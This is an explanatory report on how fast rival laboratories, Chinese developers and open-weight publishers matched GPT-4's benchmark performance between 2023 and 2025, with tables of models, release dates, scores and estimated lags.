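# How quickly GPT-4-level AI spread beyond the leading laboratories, 2023–2025

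## What GPT-4 was, and what it means for its capability to spread

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, a few months after its ChatGPT service had made such programs famous. Over the following two years, other developers reached the same level, including large American companies, smaller firms, Chinese laboratories and publishers of models that anyone can download. How quickly they did so gives a rough idea of how long a new AI capability stays with the company that first built it, and when countries with little AI industry can expect to have it. This speed is hard to measure because the same pair of models can give a delay of one year or almost two, depending on which dates one compares.

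### GPT-4 at release

GPT-4's predecessor was GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the difference between them could be subtle in casual conversation and appeared once a task was complicated enough. GPT-4 could also take images as input, but OpenAI at first gave that feature to only one partner company, and the public could input only text.

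To put numbers on the difference, OpenAI used benchmarks: fixed sets of questions with known answers, on which developers score their models. Two of them recur in every account of who caught up with GPT-4. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, with four options each, so that blind guessing earns about 25%. HumanEval asks for short functions in the programming language Python and counts how many work. The company published the results, along with scores on exams written for people, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A selection:

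| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| Uniform Bar Examination (US lawyers) | 298 of 400 | 213 of 400 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | 149 |
| AP Calculus BC (school exam, top grade 5) | 4 | 1 |
| AP English Literature (school exam, top grade 5) | 2 | 2 |
| LeetCode, hard programming problems | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 | 36 of 150 |

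The MMLU result is the clearest sign of how far ahead GPT-4 was. The best score by an outside language model under comparable conditions was 70.7%, about level with GPT-3.5. Even when the comparison included models specially tuned for a benchmark, the best outside score was 75.2%. But the gains were uneven. GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at literature essays, scored slightly worse on one mathematics contest and failed nearly all the hard programming problems. OpenAI also had people compare the two models' answers to 5,214 real user prompts without knowing which model had written which. These people preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts.

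GPT-4's bar exam result made headlines because OpenAI put its score in the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this percentile was probably based on the wrong comparison group, the people who sit the exam in February, many of whom failed it the previous July. The same score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, about the 62nd among first-time candidates, and somewhat below the middle among those who passed. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice part of the score but doubted the grading of the essays. These findings don't make GPT-4 less of an advance on GPT-3.5, but they do make the percentile a poor measure for comparing later models with GPT-4, since, unlike a raw score on a fixed test, it depends on who else took the exam.

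Even the raw scores need some care. A model trained on a benchmark's questions can answer them from memory, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI found a minority of the exam questions in GPT-4's training data, so it ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It left out one benchmark after finding parts of it in the training data. It had also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice questions from GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which GPT-4 scored 92.0% against GPT-3.5's 57.1%. OpenAI measured the MMLU score on the base model, before fine-tuning it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, whereas the public used the fine-tuned version. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the discrepancy is probably small.

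"GPT-4 level" means matching the 14 March 2023 version of GPT-4 on a stated test, so a model can reach it on MMLU but not on HumanEval. OpenAI later sold stronger versions under similar names, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are harder to match.

### What OpenAI kept to itself

The GPT-4 technical report contains little that would help someone build an equal model. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, which OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human ratings of its answers. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety.

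The "GPT-4 Technical Report" did disclose something useful to competitors, which was that OpenAI had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, before the training run was far along. OpenAI based the forecast on smaller models trained in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It fitted their results to the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computation spent, L is the resulting loss and c is the part of the error that no amount of computation removes. Nobody could copy GPT-4 from this information, but a rival deciding whether to spend tens of millions of dollars could conclude that scaling up a familiar design still improved performance, and that cheap trial runs would show roughly by how much.

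The amount of computation matters because it determines the resources a developer needs to build such a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its paper *Estimation* describes the two usual methods for making such estimates. If the developer discloses the model's size and data, the estimate is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of text fragments × the number of passes over them. If not, the estimate is based on the hardware and equals the number of chips × time × each chip's top speed × the share of that speed a real run achieves, typically 30 to 50%. For ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, the hardware method uses 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, which gives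 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-4's estimated total is about 2,600 times larger.

GPT-4's training compute could be estimated only by the hardware route, with inputs from second-hand reports. Epoch AI uses the model as its example of a "speculative" entry, a grade whose 90% interval extends a factor of about 31 in each direction. The grade reflects the least certain of compute, model size and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade implies. Still, 2 × 10^25 is only a guide to the scale of the effort. Epoch AI also points out that when a developer trains a small model on text that a larger one wrote, it is debatable whether the larger model's training compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

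### Three ways to have the capability

"Having GPT-4-level AI" can describe very different situations, such as a company paying monthly for access to a model, a university with a downloaded model, or a developer with its own training cluster.

The quickest way to get the capability is to use someone else's service, because the user needs no chips and no expertise in training. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus got GPT-4 on the day of release, with a cap on usage. Software developers could join a waiting list for the API, which lets their own programs send requests to OpenAI's computers. OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand fragments of text sent and 6 cents per thousand received. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, every paying API customer had access.

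The user also keeps no copy of the model. OpenAI set the prices and rate limits and decided how long each version would remain available. At launch it promised to support the March 2023 version, gpt-4-0314, until 14 June of that year. It later extended this to 13 September and then, after customers objected, to June 2024 at the earliest (OpenAI, *Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). Once an owner retires a version, outside researchers can no longer run new tests on it.

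Downloaded weights offer much more independence. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine what the model produces. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge, modify it, and keep using it even if the developer later regrets releasing it. OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights, so this kind of access depended on another developer training a comparable model and releasing its weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one candidate for the first such model, came out in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. Its 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, more than any single AI chip of the time could hold, so in practice running it required a well-equipped server. Having a copy of the weights is also not enough, by itself, to produce the next, better model.

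For that, an actor has to train a model itself. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, did so with Pangu Ultra, using an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total. A developer in this position has the staff, the data and the machinery, and can correct, retrain and replace its model without anyone's permission, though it may still depend on others for chips. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from only twelve developers, and could not rule out another 22 models. The list shows who could pay for a training run of roughly that size, but not whether the resulting models equalled GPT-4.

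The barrier has since almost disappeared for the richest companies. GPT-4's original training run took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month. A government without many advanced chips gains nothing directly from this, but it may well benefit if one of those companies publishes the weights of a model it trains.

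### Which dates to subtract

The lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of performance and the first model of some other kind, such as open-weight or Chinese, to reach it. Both dates are debatable.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval before release at 218 days. During that time, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts attack the model and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Some people used GPT-4 before its official release without knowing it, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on an early version for five weeks, as Microsoft later confirmed (Fortune, 2023). Existing API customers did not all get access to GPT-4 until 6 July 2023, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023).

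Taking the weights of Llama 3.1 405B as the end point, purely for illustration, the choice of starting date does this to the answer:

| The clock starts when | Date | Lag to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | August 2022 | about 23 months |
| Bing begins to use an early version | February 2023 | about 17 months |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | about 16 months |
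| All existing API customers have access | 6 July 2023 | about 12 months |

The August date is the better starting point for measuring how far ahead OpenAI's engineers were. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from the initial training and hardly at all from later adjustments, so the ability that benchmarks measure existed seven months before outsiders could test it. But developers rarely disclose when training ended, whereas release dates are public. Followers also take some time between training and release, so comparing release dates cancels part of the error, though perhaps not all of it. Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that leading American laboratories spend longer on safety testing than their Chinese competitors, which would make the measured lag too short. They reply that such delays are not new, and cite GPT-4's 218 days as proof. But because GPT-4's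 delay was so long, a lag counted from its release probably understates OpenAI's technical lead by some months.

From here on the clock starts at public release unless the text states otherwise.

The interval can end on the day a follower announces its model, the day the model becomes generally available, or the day its weights are released. An announcement is the weakest of these markers because outsiders cannot check it. For example, OpenAI presented GPT-4's image input on 14 March 2023 but did not yet let the public use it. Only the release of weights matters for an actor that wants to run a model independently.

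### Looking forward and looking back

Seeing whether lags are growing or shrinking also requires assigning each one a date. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched o1-preview on several benchmarks. The lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

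The forward-looking lag is dated to September 2024. It measures how long followers will need to match today's best model, which is usually what a government wants to know. In September nobody could have known the figure, and in December one could only have said that it was at least three months. The most recent gaps are still open, and a trend plotted without them makes followers seem to be speeding up, because the only recent gaps it includes are those short enough to have closed already.

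The backward-looking lag for January 2025 instead measures the age of the frontier model that the best follower had matched by then. It can always be calculated, but it grows by a day every day between releases and then drops suddenly when a follower matches a newer frontier model. By the composite score of Cloutier and colleagues, the best open-weight model at the start of that January, DeepSeek's V3, was about equal to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the previous May. The lag was therefore around eight months on 19 January. DeepSeek released R1 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.3 months on the benchmarks where R1 matched o1-preview.

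Whether R1 had caught up with o1-preview depends on the test. On the reasoning benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for this period, R1 was 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025. That makes the lag 8.5 months, about twice as long as it would be if R1 had already caught up.

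## Who released a GPT-4-level model, and when

The first rival model clearly level with GPT-4 was Claude 3 Opus, which the American company Anthropic announced on 4 March 2024, just under a year after GPT-4's release. Meta published the first downloadable model to pass that level, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024, and the Chinese company Alibaba had one by September at the latest. By the end of 2024, seventeen organisations besides OpenAI had models that users rated above the original GPT-4.

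These dates depend on the test, and some tests give odd results. In December 2023, Google's mid-sized Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 67.7% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, just above GPT-4's 67.0%, but it was almost 15 points behind GPT-4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For a broader measure, Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8 and a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scores 118.0, so the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is roughly eight points.

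Differences of a point or two on this index mean little, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-4 runs from 121.4 to 133.4. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 121.7, and using it as the target would give earlier dates for several matches.

The table lists the main candidates, including those that fell short, with the months since GPT-4's release. "Open" stands for downloadable weights.

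| Model | Developer, country | Released | Access | Months | Result against GPT-4 (MMLU 86.4%, HumanEval 67.0%, ECI 125.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Anthropic, US | 11 July 2023 | Closed | 3.9 | Short: ECI 119.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, US | Early December 2023 (announced) | Closed | 8.8 | Mixed: HumanEval 74.4%, MMLU 83.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google, US | 15 February 2024 | Closed | 11.1 | Mixed: HumanEval 71.9%, MMLU 81.9%; ECI 127.1 for the May version |
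| Mistral Large | Mistral AI, France | 26 February 2024 | Closed | 11.5 | Short: ECI 120.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic, US | 4 March 2024 | Closed | 11.7 | Match: MMLU 86.8%, HumanEval 84.9%, ECI 126.9 |
| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection, US | 7 March 2024 | Closed | 11.8 | Company's own claim |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba, China | 7 June 2024 | Open | 14.8 | Near tie: ECI 125.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 23 July 2024 | Open | 16.3 | Match: MMLU 88.6%, HumanEval 89.0%, ECI 129.0 |
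| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI, France | 24 July 2024 | Open, non-commercial | 16.4 | Match: ECI 127.5 |
| Grok-2 | xAI, US | 13 August 2024 | Closed | 17.0 | Match: ECI 130.8 for the December version |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba, China | 19 September 2024 | Open | 18.2 | Match: ECI 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 26 December 2024 | Open | 21.5 | Match: ECI 133.0 |
| Various models | Cohere (Canada), Reka (US), Zhipu and 01.AI (China) | By 31 December 2024 | Various | 21.6 at most | Match on users' votes |

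### Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude 2, released four months after GPT-4, was the first serious candidate for a GPT-4-level model. But it scores closer to GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and its November 2023 update, Claude 2.1, scores slightly lower than Claude 2.

In December 2023, Google's *Gemini* reported that the company's largest model, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.04% on MMLU, above GPT-4's 86.4% and the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators give for human experts. But Google and OpenAI tested their models differently. Ultra wrote out several chains of reasoning for each question, for example 8 or 32, and gave the answer they shared if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it gave its single most likely answer without reasoning. OpenAI showed GPT-4 five example questions and took its answer. According to the comparison table in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Ultra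 scored 83.7% under OpenAI's conditions, nearly three points below GPT-4.

Ultra compares better with GPT-4 on other tests. Anthropic's table has scores for both models on eight benchmarks, and Ultra leads on six, though some margins are tiny (53.2% against 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems) and the test conditions sometimes differed. Ultra fell furthest behind on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where it scored 87.8% against GPT-4's 95.3%. Google suspected that such scores depended on what was in a model's training data. When it trained Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web pages matching HellaSwag's practice material, Ultra scored 96.0% on a variant of the test where GPT-4 scored 92.3%. A developer that was less careful about its training data could therefore have announced a win on HellaSwag with a model that was no better at anything else.

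Ultra was probably close to GPT-4, but Google's claim that it had clearly passed GPT-4 on MMLU came from the change in testing method. Outside tests from the time don't settle the matter. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, a January 2024 comparison, found Gemini "far inferior" to GPT-4 on text and code, but better at translation.

 Since 13 December developers had been able to use the smaller Gemini Pro, so this verdict probably concerns Pro rather than Ultra.

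Google's next model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out on 15 February 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, named it the earliest model that users later ranked above the original GPT-4. On benchmarks, it scored well above GPT-4 on MATH and moderately above it on HumanEval, but 4.5 points below it on MMLU. Epoch AI has no score for the February version, and the May version's score of 127.1 may partly reflect later improvements. If the February version was already as good as the May one, Google reached GPT-4's level 18 days before Anthropic.

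Claude 3 Opus has the strongest claim to matching GPT-4 because it did well on almost every test. On the day it was announced, Willison (2024) wrote in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that no other model's published scores had consistently beaten GPT-4's in the twelve months since GPT-4's release. The size of Opus's lead varied widely. It scored 50.4% against GPT-4's 35.7% on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 86.8% against 86.4% on MMLU. On exams written for people, Opus scored lower than GPT-4 on the law school admission test (161 against 163) and on two of the three parts of the GRE, the American graduate admission exam.

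Anthropic took most of the GPT-4 scores it compared Opus with from OpenAI's March 2023 report. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that researchers had measured higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had been selling since November. Opus therefore matched GPT-4 as first released, but it's less certain that it beat OpenAI's best model at the time. Opus also cost more than GPT-4 Turbo, at $15 rather than $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $75 rather than $30 per million output tokens.

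### Smaller and newer firms

Mistral AI, a young French company, released Mistral Large a week before Opus. Willison (2024), *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, judged that Mistral Large might not quite outperform GPT-4 but was clearly in the same class. Epoch AI later scored it at 120.9, about five points below GPT-4, though the uncertainty range is wide enough to include a tie. The first Mistral model that can defensibly be called a match for GPT-4 is Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024.

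Inflection, the maker of a chatbot called Pi, announced on 7 March 2024 that its new model, Inflection-2.5, compared well with GPT-4 on benchmarks. The evidence for this claim is mainly the company's own comparison. Two weeks later Microsoft "sort-of acquired" the company, as Willison put it, and he thought its models were unlikely to be developed further. Inflection is not on his end-of-year list of organisations with models ahead of GPT-4, perhaps because nobody entered Inflection-2.5 in the ranking he used.

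xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got there in August 2024 with Grok-2. That October, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, reported the findings of the investment firm Air Street Capital, which counted Grok-2 among the models that had equalled or narrowly passed GPT-4o on some benchmarks. A match with the weaker original GPT-4 therefore seems safe, even though Epoch AI's score is for a version from December.

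The Canadian company Cohere and the American start-up Reka both had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in users' votes by 31 December 2024. That is only the latest possible date, and either company may have reached that level months earlier.

### Chinese developers

In November 2023 the Beijing company 01.AI released Yi-34B, a downloadable model that scores 116.8 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below GPT-3.5. In June 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which scores 125.4. That is less than half a point below GPT-4, a difference well within the index's uncertainty.

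If a half-point shortfall counts as a tie, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 was Qwen2-72B, in June 2024, just under 15 months after GPT-4. If a model must equal or exceed GPT-4's score, the first was Qwen2.5-72B, on 19 September, 18 months after GPT-4. The index is not precise enough to separate scores half a point apart, so the lag is better given as 15 to 18 months. Measured from Claude 3 Opus, the lag is three to six and a half months.

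The evidence that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 is much stronger. Even the low end of its range, 129.4, is above GPT-4's central estimate, and its score of 133.0 is higher than the 128.8 of the first version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek may have matched GPT-4 sooner with V2.5, which it released in September 2024, but Epoch AI has no score for that model. Zhipu, 01.AI and Tencent, the company behind the WeChat messaging service, had all passed the original GPT-4 in users' votes by the end of the year.

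### Open weights

Downloadable models approached GPT-4 in fairly regular steps. On Epoch AI's index, the best of them at various dates were this far from GPT-4's 125.8:

| Model | Released | ECI | Difference from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 113.2 | −12.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI) | December 2023 | 117.8 | −8.0 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 122.5 | −3.3 |
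| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | June 2024 | 125.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | +3.2 |

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. In *LLaMa*, study notes written that day, Matuschak estimated that it trailed GPT-4 by about 16 months, judging by MMLU, HumanEval and the school arithmetic problems of GSM-8K. The 405B model beat GPT-4 by about 2 points on MMLU and 22 on HumanEval. Of the two smaller versions Meta released at the same time, the 70-billion-parameter model was within half a point of GPT-4 on both MMLU and Epoch AI's index. The 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 by more than five points on HumanEval but scored 115.1 on the index, below GPT-3.5, so by 2024 a good HumanEval score was no longer evidence of GPT-4's general ability.

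Llama 3.1 405B is usually considered the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, and the index supports this under the strict rule. If ties count, the first was Qwen2-72B, released six weeks earlier. If the comparison is with the weaker June 2023 version of GPT-4, the first was Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4's original release. Open-weight models therefore took 13 to 16 months to match GPT-4, and 16 months is the more cautious estimate.

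For a user with little hardware, Alibaba's September release may have mattered more than Meta's in July. Qwen2.5-72B scores within a tenth of a point of Llama 3.1 405B on the index but has less than a fifth as many parameters, so its weights take up only about 145 gigabytes. By the end of 2024 Willison was running models he considered GPT-4 class, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from December, on a two-year-old laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. They left little memory for anything else, but he had previously assumed that such a model needed a server with at least one $40,000 chip. The delay for open weights has since shortened, and Epoch AI estimates that they were an average of four months behind the best closed models in the first part of 2026.

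### Why a year, and why several at once

In December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, Willison asked what OpenAI knew that nobody else did. On 8 March 2024 he wrote that the GPT-4 barrier had fallen, because four companies had released models near or above its level in four weeks: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. He noted that none had downloadable weights and that not all clearly beat GPT-4. Later evidence supports his assessment of Opus and probably of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Mistral Large falls short and Inflection-2.5 remains unproven.

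The four companies may have finished at about the same time because they were all reacting to GPT-4's release. A rival that started a similar training run that day and kept to OpenAI's schedule would have released its model in the second half of January 2024. A company first had to find enough chips, data and staff, but it could make up time by testing for a shorter time than OpenAI had. Anthropic's dates fit this explanation. It trained the Claude 3 models on web text from up to August 2023, so it cannot have finished them until several months after GPT-4 came out. But none of the four companies has said when it began, and some may have been working towards such a model before March 2023.

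Running the training was also difficult. Google had built large language models for years, yet Gemini Ultra required many more chips than its previous flagship, PaLM 2, spread over several data centres. With so many chips, some are always breaking down. Developers usually save the state of the model to storage at intervals and restart from the last copy after a failure, but at this scale that would have wasted too much time. Google instead kept spare copies in the chips' working memory, which raised the share of time spent on useful computation from 85% to 97%. It also had to find chips that made wrong calculations without any warning, a problem it expected to disturb the training every week or two. Google does not say how many months these problems added. They do suggest that, besides having money and a known design, a company had to learn to run a machine of this size before it could match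 GPT-4.

Release dates also leave out models that companies kept private. If Google or Anthropic had held back an equally good model in the autumn of 2023, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4 a year before, the public record would look the same. It is even harder to know which companies could have matched GPT-4 sooner if they had chosen to spend the money. Meta had the staff to build Llama 2 70B in mid-2023, but we can't infer from this whether it could have trained the 405B model a year earlier than it did.

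### From one leader to many

On 31 December 2024, Willison counted 70 models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The models came from 18 organisations: OpenAI, nine other American organisations, five Chinese ones, and one each from France, Canada and Israel. He remarked that building a model better than GPT-4 had been a huge deal in 2023 but was no longer particularly notable.

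The count probably overstates how many organisations could have built GPT-4 on their own. Once Meta and Alibaba had published the weights of strong models, anyone could fine-tune a copy and enter the result. Princeton University, for example, is on the list but is unlikely to have trained a model of this class from scratch. The count does show how many organisations could offer such a model, which is easier than building one. Prices also fell over this period. At the end of 2024 OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o, a twelfth of GPT-4's price a year earlier. Willison attributed the drop to competition and greater efficiency.

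GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, longer than any later model, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). Epoch AI dates Opus to 29 February 2024, the date in its version label. Counting to the public announcement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude 3 model series with ‘near-human’ capabilities in some areas* (2024) covered on 4 March, adds four days. Seventeen models led the index between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations, that GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared and that competition has since become much fiercer.

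The figure of 352 days is uncertain. Opus took first place by one point, and Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even within the margin of error. Epoch AI also revises old scores as it adds benchmarks. A later edition, used in its *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, moved several models from early 2024 by about a point, as much as Opus's lead. There is also no score for the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. If that version was as good as its April 2024 update, which scores 127.6, then GPT-4 itself led for only 237 days, but OpenAI kept the lead until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, fifteen months after GPT-4.

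The median of seven weeks has a similar problem, because companies often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's o1, which led until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Rivals therefore took 194 days to overtake OpenAI, about twice as long as either model led.

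## How long the lag was on benchmarks, users' votes and unpublished tests

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from about one month to sixteen months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives an average lag of three months in a study from October 2025 and four months in one from May 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI had put the lag at about a year. The estimates differ partly because some are for the time it took to match one model, GPT-4, while others are averages over many models, most of which held the lead for far less time than GPT-4 did.

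### Epoch AI's estimates

The oldest of the three estimates comes from a November 2024 report. According to TIME, Epoch AI found that the best open models performed about as well as the best closed models of a year earlier. According to the report, Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

A year later Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated the exercise with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found a much shorter lag. He drew one line through the best closed models over time and another through the best open-weight models, and measured the time between the lines at each score. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The difference in score on a given date averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14, which is slightly more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same index. The interval is wide partly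 because the gap kept opening and closing. For a few weeks in the summer of 2024 there was no gap, since Epoch AI rates Llama 3.1 405B as equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

The May 2026 study, by Jack Edwards and Emberson, calculated the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better. The number of days since then was that day's lag. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

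The word "significantly" makes this definition easier to meet. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated all the scores each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than its target in at least 5% of the samples. A model that is probably worse than its target can therefore count as equal to it. When Edwards and Emberson instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

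Epoch AI describes the four-month lag as slightly longer than the three months it had found before. I would not read much into the increase, because the interval around the earlier estimate already included four months and the two studies calculated the lag differently.

### One lag for each score

Epoch AI's October 2025 scores are enough to reproduce the 16-month lag and to show where the three months come from. In that edition, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.6. The first open-weight models to score higher were Llama 3.1 70B, by a tenth of a point, and Llama 3.1 405B, by up to four points depending on the version. Meta released both on 23 July 2024, 497 days or 16.3 months after GPT-4. In the May 2026 edition, the 70B model falls just below GPT-4, but the 405B model still scores higher, so the date stays the same.

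The table repeats this subtraction for every whole-number score from 120 to 139, using the best version of each model. It starts at 120 because GPT-3.5 scores 119.6, and it stops at 139 because no open-weight model in that edition scores 140.

| ECI score | First model to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120–121 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | 13.2 |
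| 122–125 | GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 13.8 |
| 126 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 4.6 |
| 127 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.4 |
| 128 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2.3 |
| 129 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 1.1 |
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Phi-4 (Microsoft), December 2024 | 5.7 |
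| 131–132 | o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.4 |
| 133–136 | o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| 137 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 1.1 |
| 138–139 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 5.3 |

The lag averages 6.7 months over all twenty scores. It averages 13.6 months for the six scores that GPT-4 reached first and 3.8 months for the fourteen higher ones.

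The lag drops abruptly just above GPT-4's own score. Open-weight developers took 16.3 months to match GPT-4 but only 4.6 months to reach a score of 126, less than half a point higher. No model in the table reached 126 until Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, so the lag for that score is measured from almost a year later. Llama 3.1 405B then passed GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on the same day, 16 months after the oldest of them came out and a little over two months after the newest. Fortune (2024) reported that October that Air Street Capital had also listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models level with GPT-4o on some benchmarks.

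On 22 July 2024 the best open-weight model was Qwen2-72B, which scores slightly less than GPT-4, so open-weight models were more than 16 months behind if a match requires at least an equal score. On 23 July they were about one month behind, because Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than every model released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Measurements made in early July and in August could therefore have led to opposite conclusions about whether open-weight developers were keeping up.

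The table's average of 6.7 months is still nearly twice Epoch AI's 3.5. Much of the difference is probably because Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up if its score is not statistically significantly below the earlier model's. By that rule, DeepSeek-V2, at 125.3, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, and DeepSeek-R1, at 138.0, might count as having caught up with o1, at 140.7, in January 2025. The average also depends on which scores the table includes. If the table started at 126, its average would be almost the same as Epoch AI's.

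Counting DeepSeek-V2 as a match also cuts the shortest defensible lag for a Chinese model from 15 months to 14, because the model was released on 7 May 2024, a month before Qwen2-72B. But DeepSeek-V2 is a weaker candidate than Qwen2-72B because it scores 1.6 points below GPT-4 in the May 2026 edition.

These averages also leave out gaps that have not yet closed. In October 2025, ten months after o1's release, no open-weight model had matched it in Epoch AI's scores. Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because recent open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had too few benchmark results to receive a score. The later edition partly confirms this. In it, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scores 145.8 and o1 scores 142.8, so the lag behind o1 was about seven months. That was well above the average but less than half the lag behind GPT-4.

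### Other indices and a single test

Other composite scores show different lags for 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a page that tracks 324 open models, uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to match each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score. The widest gap is 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek-V3. The gap has since shrunk to between about 2 and 3.5 months.

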